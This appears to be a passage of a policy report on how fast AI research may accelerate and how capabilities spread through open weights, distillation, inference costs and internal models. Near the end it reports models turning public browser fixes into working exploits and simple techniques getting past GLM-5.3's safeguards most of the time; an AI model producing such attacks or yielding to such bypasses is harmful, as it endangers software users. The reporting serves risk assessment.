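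*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that developers wait before deploying a new model internally, at first for 10 days and possibly later for up to 90. Before the wait begins, the developer sends an auditor a short digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights. During the wait, the developer may keep training the model but may use it only for safety tests. If training were also paused, untried ideas for better algorithms would accumulate, and the developer could use them all at once when training resumed. Developers would also have a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

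A limit on research compute would slow the loop more directly, because it would leave less compute for both the copies and their experiments. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers shift most of their capabilities research compute to serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The developer would therefore earn more from its current model while developing the next one more slowly.

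elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps to waits but would ideally combine them, since a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later. Both need outside checks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when pre-training begins, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. The blog does find some support for the delay in Anthropic's October prospectus, which told investors that it had put off pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk.

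### How fast do forecasters expect the loop to be?

METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, found that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times. This measures the speedup from the loop, but only at one moment. A doubled pace is consistent with every column of the first table above, because AI could double the pace once and then add little more. Repeating the measurement with the next generation or two would be more informative. If help from those models made progress four and then eight times as fast, the loop would be accelerating.

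Many people still moved their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project now has a baseline scenario with an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to *AI #194*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to a summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Mowshowitz takes a 2027 explosion seriously but thinks people changed their minds too much in response to METR's report, partly because they had changed them too little before.

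In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find good evidence of rapid progress towards full automation of AI research, but consider it less clear how much this will speed up capabilities. We would expect that uncertainty from the equations, since the same amount of automation can lead to an explosion or a modest boost depending on β, ρ and the ceiling on useful researchers.

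Erdil expects a slower loop than Kokotajlo does. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate introduced by Patel (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he helped develop the case for increasing returns to AI and does not reject very fast growth in principle.

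Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the debate, is between the two on timing. He predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he answers a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like this happening. Patel agrees that today's models can't automate most white-collar jobs because they lack basic abilities to learn. This weakness may matter less in AI development than in other work, because much of AI engineering consists of tasks that a program can check within minutes.

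Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027 that will soon be easy to check. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

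## How quickly do capabilities spread when models can be copied?

A developer can copy a new model to another data centre in minutes, but the model's abilities take longer to reach people who could use them. Customers can rent copies from the developer, but only if it has enough chips to run them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but these models are months behind the best closed ones, and the large ones need expensive hardware. Rivals can train their own models on a leading model's answers, but they need access to that model and a lot of computing power. Organisations also have to put the copies to productive use, which often means changing how they work.

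### Renting copies when chips are scarce

A developer can offer a finished model to all its customers on the same day, but it can't run unlimited copies for them. Anthropic's customers already want more compute than the company has. At the growth rates that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, demand for tokens would, within a year, roughly triple relative to the capacity of chips. Developers would then have to raise prices, set quotas or make customers wait.

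Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that new abilities will be even scarcer if developers get them mainly by having models reason for longer, because the same chips can then handle fewer tasks. Ord uses a rule of thumb to compare this approach with more pre-training:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

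Under this rule, matching the benefit of 100 times as much pre-training takes about 720 times as much inference. Suppose a developer has 100 times as many chips as it used for its last model. If it pre-trains a larger model in the Chinchilla proportions, the chips can run ten times as many copies as before. If it keeps the old model and has it reason 720 times as long, the chips can handle about a seventh as many tasks.

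The first AI system to match a person at some job might therefore cost more than the person's wages. Researchers could study it, and governments could see what it does, before it had much effect on the economy. People with more money could also buy better answers. When Ord wrote, OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the version of its model that used the most inference.

High inference costs would also limit what people could do with stolen or openly released weights. They would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for every task. Running the model at the scale of a leading commercial service would cost far more than it cost to train.

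However, these costs have fallen quickly. If the cost of a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, a 100-fold premium disappears in two to three years. Chinese developers are still cutting prices. DeepSeek and MiniMax both released cheaper, faster updates in October 2026, and MiniMax claims a 70% reduction in cost, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*.

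High costs also offer little protection when a few successes are enough to do harm, because a criminal who needs only one working attack doesn't need thousands of copies of a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

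### How far behind are open-weight models?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back. The main delay comes before that, while open-weight developers work to match the best closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay by taking an open-weight model's score on an Artificial Analysis index and finding the first day that a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

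On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The open-weight lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day because nobody released a better open-weight model, so measuring the lag on release day favors open-weight models.

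Epoch AI avoided this problem by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, but it rose to six when Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher.

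Open-weight models do worse on tests that their developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks and finds a longer lag on the private ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also included two unpublished tests in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measured the lag in cybersecurity.

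| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General index, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Several | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | Several | 8 to 10 months |
| Five fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
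| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The lag can also depend on the length of the task. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on narrow cybersecurity tasks but only a seven-month-old one on longer exercises.

Being a few months behind matters less once the older capabilities are good enough to sell. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025. It judges that by August 2026, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth.

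A company that downloads a model also needs chips to run it. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro fill eleven H100s, so the company would probably rent two servers with eight chips each. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs $768 a day, however little the company uses the model. If a hosting company charged $1 per million tokens for the same model, using the host would be cheaper for anyone who needed fewer than about 770 million tokens a day. Small users therefore gain from open weights mainly because many hosts can offer the same model and compete on price.

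Smaller models can run on much cheaper machines. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best AI systems from no more than a year earlier.

### American companies that use Chinese models

The Republican chairs of two US House committees, the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, investigated how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. In a report published on 20 November 2026, the committees found that these models were already widely used across the American economy (House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2026). Companies chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed models. The committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

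Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so sales figures are a poor measure of how far these models have spread.

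*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested by American customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, came from open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers can easily switch between models, so they may be more sensitive to price than other companies. But the figure also leaves out companies like Airbnb that run models on their own servers.

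Companies can also train a downloaded model further. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it didn't have to pre-train its own model. Cursor now plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

The committee chairs compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their warning that removing the models later would take years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars. DoorDash estimates that it would need six months to replace one model that is part of a larger system. Replacing a model can take significant time, but unlike replacing Huawei's equipment, it doesn't require new hardware. Uren also finds the chairs' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy".

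### Learning from a rival's answers

A company that can't get the weights of a rival's model can still learn from that model's answers through distillation. It sends the model many prompts, saves the responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The responses can include worked solutions and records of agents using tools, so the new model can learn successful methods directly instead of finding them through trial and error.

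Anthropic alleges that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way. If the exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total about 26 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, they would have cost about $650,000. By comparison, in the first nine months of 2025 MiniMax spent $142 million on compute for purposes other than serving. Long agent sessions would raise the cost, but distillation would probably still be cheap compared with a developer's other research.

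The House committees go further and attribute much of China's apparent progress to abilities taken from American models. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports their claim that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the American models' answers. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. The number of exchanges can't settle this dispute, because it doesn't measure how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

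Distillation has practical limits. The imitator needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it, and the new model learns only from the rival model's responses to the imitator's prompts. Distillation also can't begin until the imitator has access to the rival's model. American developers have made distillation harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defences against it in October 2026.

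Chinese developers also have less access to chips than before. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies, and Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese lag, previously three to six months, could grow to nine. By Raschka's measure, the lag was still about three months in early December, but restrictions on training chips would take time to affect finished models.

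### Can a small budget catch up?

Cheaper chips and better algorithms could help models spread even without distillation. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the MIT researchers Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue that a developer with a small, fixed budget will eventually come close to one whose budget keeps growing. In their simulation, two developers each start with $1,000 for training. One increases its budget 3.6-fold every year, while the other, which trains the "meek" model, keeps spending the same amount. According to Murray's *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, the gap between their models peaks after about five years and then narrows.

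The result depends on diminishing returns to compute. The simulation measures how well each model predicts text, and under a scaling law, every tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining avoidable error. The leader soon has little error left to remove, while hardware and algorithms keep improving for both developers. Better algorithms double effective compute about every eight months, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's brief *AI* (2026).

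In a simplified version, suppose the remaining error is proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is effective compute. Chips deliver 1.4 times more compute per dollar each year than the year before, and algorithms double effective compute every eight months. The meek developer's effective compute then grows about fourfold a year without any extra spending, and the leader's grows about 14-fold.

| Years | Leader's training budget | Error left, meek model | Error left, leader | Gap |
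|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 2 | $13,000 | 76% | 59% | 17 points |
| 5 | $605,000 | 50% | 26% | 24 points |
| 10 | $366 million | 25% | 7% | 18 points |
| 20 | $134 trillion | 6% | 0.5% | 6 points |

The leader could never spend the $134 trillion in the last row, because that is more than the world economy produces in a year. But if the leader's budget stopped growing sooner, the meek model would catch up faster.

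Developers can now get more capability from a given amount of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as much training compute as GPT-4, which came out in 2023, yet it scored 148 on Epoch's index compared with GPT-4's 126. It also scored within two points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and, by Epoch's speculative estimate, used more than ten times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. These figures leave out the compute used for experiments, which made up most of the research compute at the Chinese developers that have published accounts.

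A small gap in predicting text could still be a large gap in useful work. If one model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the first completes a 100-step task 37% of the time and the second 90%. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that small differences can matter a lot when models compete directly, for example in games. They are unsure whether their result holds for models that learn from synthetic data or choose what to learn from, since such models could go beyond imitating people. The same doubt applies to reinforcement learning, which is now a large part of training.

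Another assumption is that both developers get the same algorithms. Leading companies keep many of theirs secret, and copies of their best models may help them find more. The gap could then keep growing even if the returns to compute diminish.

A weaker version of the argument needs fewer assumptions. If effective compute per dollar grows fourfold a year, in five years $1,000 will buy about as much as $1 million does today. A small developer could then reach today's level on that budget, even if the leader had moved much further ahead. This matters most for abilities that are dangerous above some fixed level. The MIT researchers therefore see the period before convergence as a chance for regulators to set safety standards while only a few large companies have the most capable models.

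### Putting copies to productive use

An organisation with access to a capable model may not be able to use it well. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the models, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects.

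Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as an example. AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs, but clinical trials still take years because of safety risks and regulation. Suppose it takes four years to find a drug and six years to test it. Even if copies of a model could find the drug in a day, patients would still wait about six years. Kapoor and colleagues think people often stop there when they should ask how to make testing faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations. If testing took three years, the wait would fall to about three years.

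*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them. Each happens at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected the full economic and social effects to take decades. Copying weights speeds up only part of this process. Once one hospital has a useful diagnostic model, a thousand others can install it, but each still has to connect the model to its records, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

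Adoption has been much faster in some kinds of work. Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly, and Airbnb and DoorDash began using Chinese models routinely while those models were still new. Coding and customer support are relatively easy to start with because a company can try a model on a few tasks, check the results and go back to the old method if necessary, so fast adoption there is weak evidence of how quickly hospitals or courts will adopt models.

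Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and more open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced. If that gap lasts, many organisations will have to keep people in charge of the work and can add copies only as fast as those people can check the output.

Better models could also make adoption easier by connecting themselves to old software or teaching staff to use them. But extra copies can't grant regulatory approval or make patients in a clinical trial respond sooner, so the slowest parts of adoption may change least.

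### Models that stay inside the company

All the measured lags compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. If developers have better models that they haven't released, the full delay is

lag behind the best existing model = lag behind the best public model + time the best model stays internal

The second part can be as long as the first. For example, according to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. Adding four months to the 93-day lag that Raschka measured would give about seven months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that open-weight developers take as long to match the next closed model as they took to match the last.

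The delay between training a model and releasing it may be growing. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, but that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Unreleased models have already produced important work, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude.

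Keeping a model internal blocks most of the ways its abilities spread, because customers can't rent copies and rivals can't collect its answers for distillation. The developer can still run as many copies as its chips allow, including for research on the next model, so its lead could grow even while public models stayed the same. The risks inside the company would remain, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

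Delaying public access to one model doesn't stop other developers from reaching the same ability. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and anyone could download it. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Barry, measuring for Epoch AI, also found GLM-5.3 only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

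The restricted release therefore gave defenders about five months to fix software before a comparable model, GLM-5.3, became public. If Anthropic had kept its model entirely internal, outside defenders could not have used it during that time.

Some people think developers could compromise by keeping their best models internal and selling products built on them for business, science and mathematics. A customer might receive a finished proof or a repaired program without being able to query the model freely. Rivals would then have less material for distillation, but the developer would decide which problems its most capable copies worked on.
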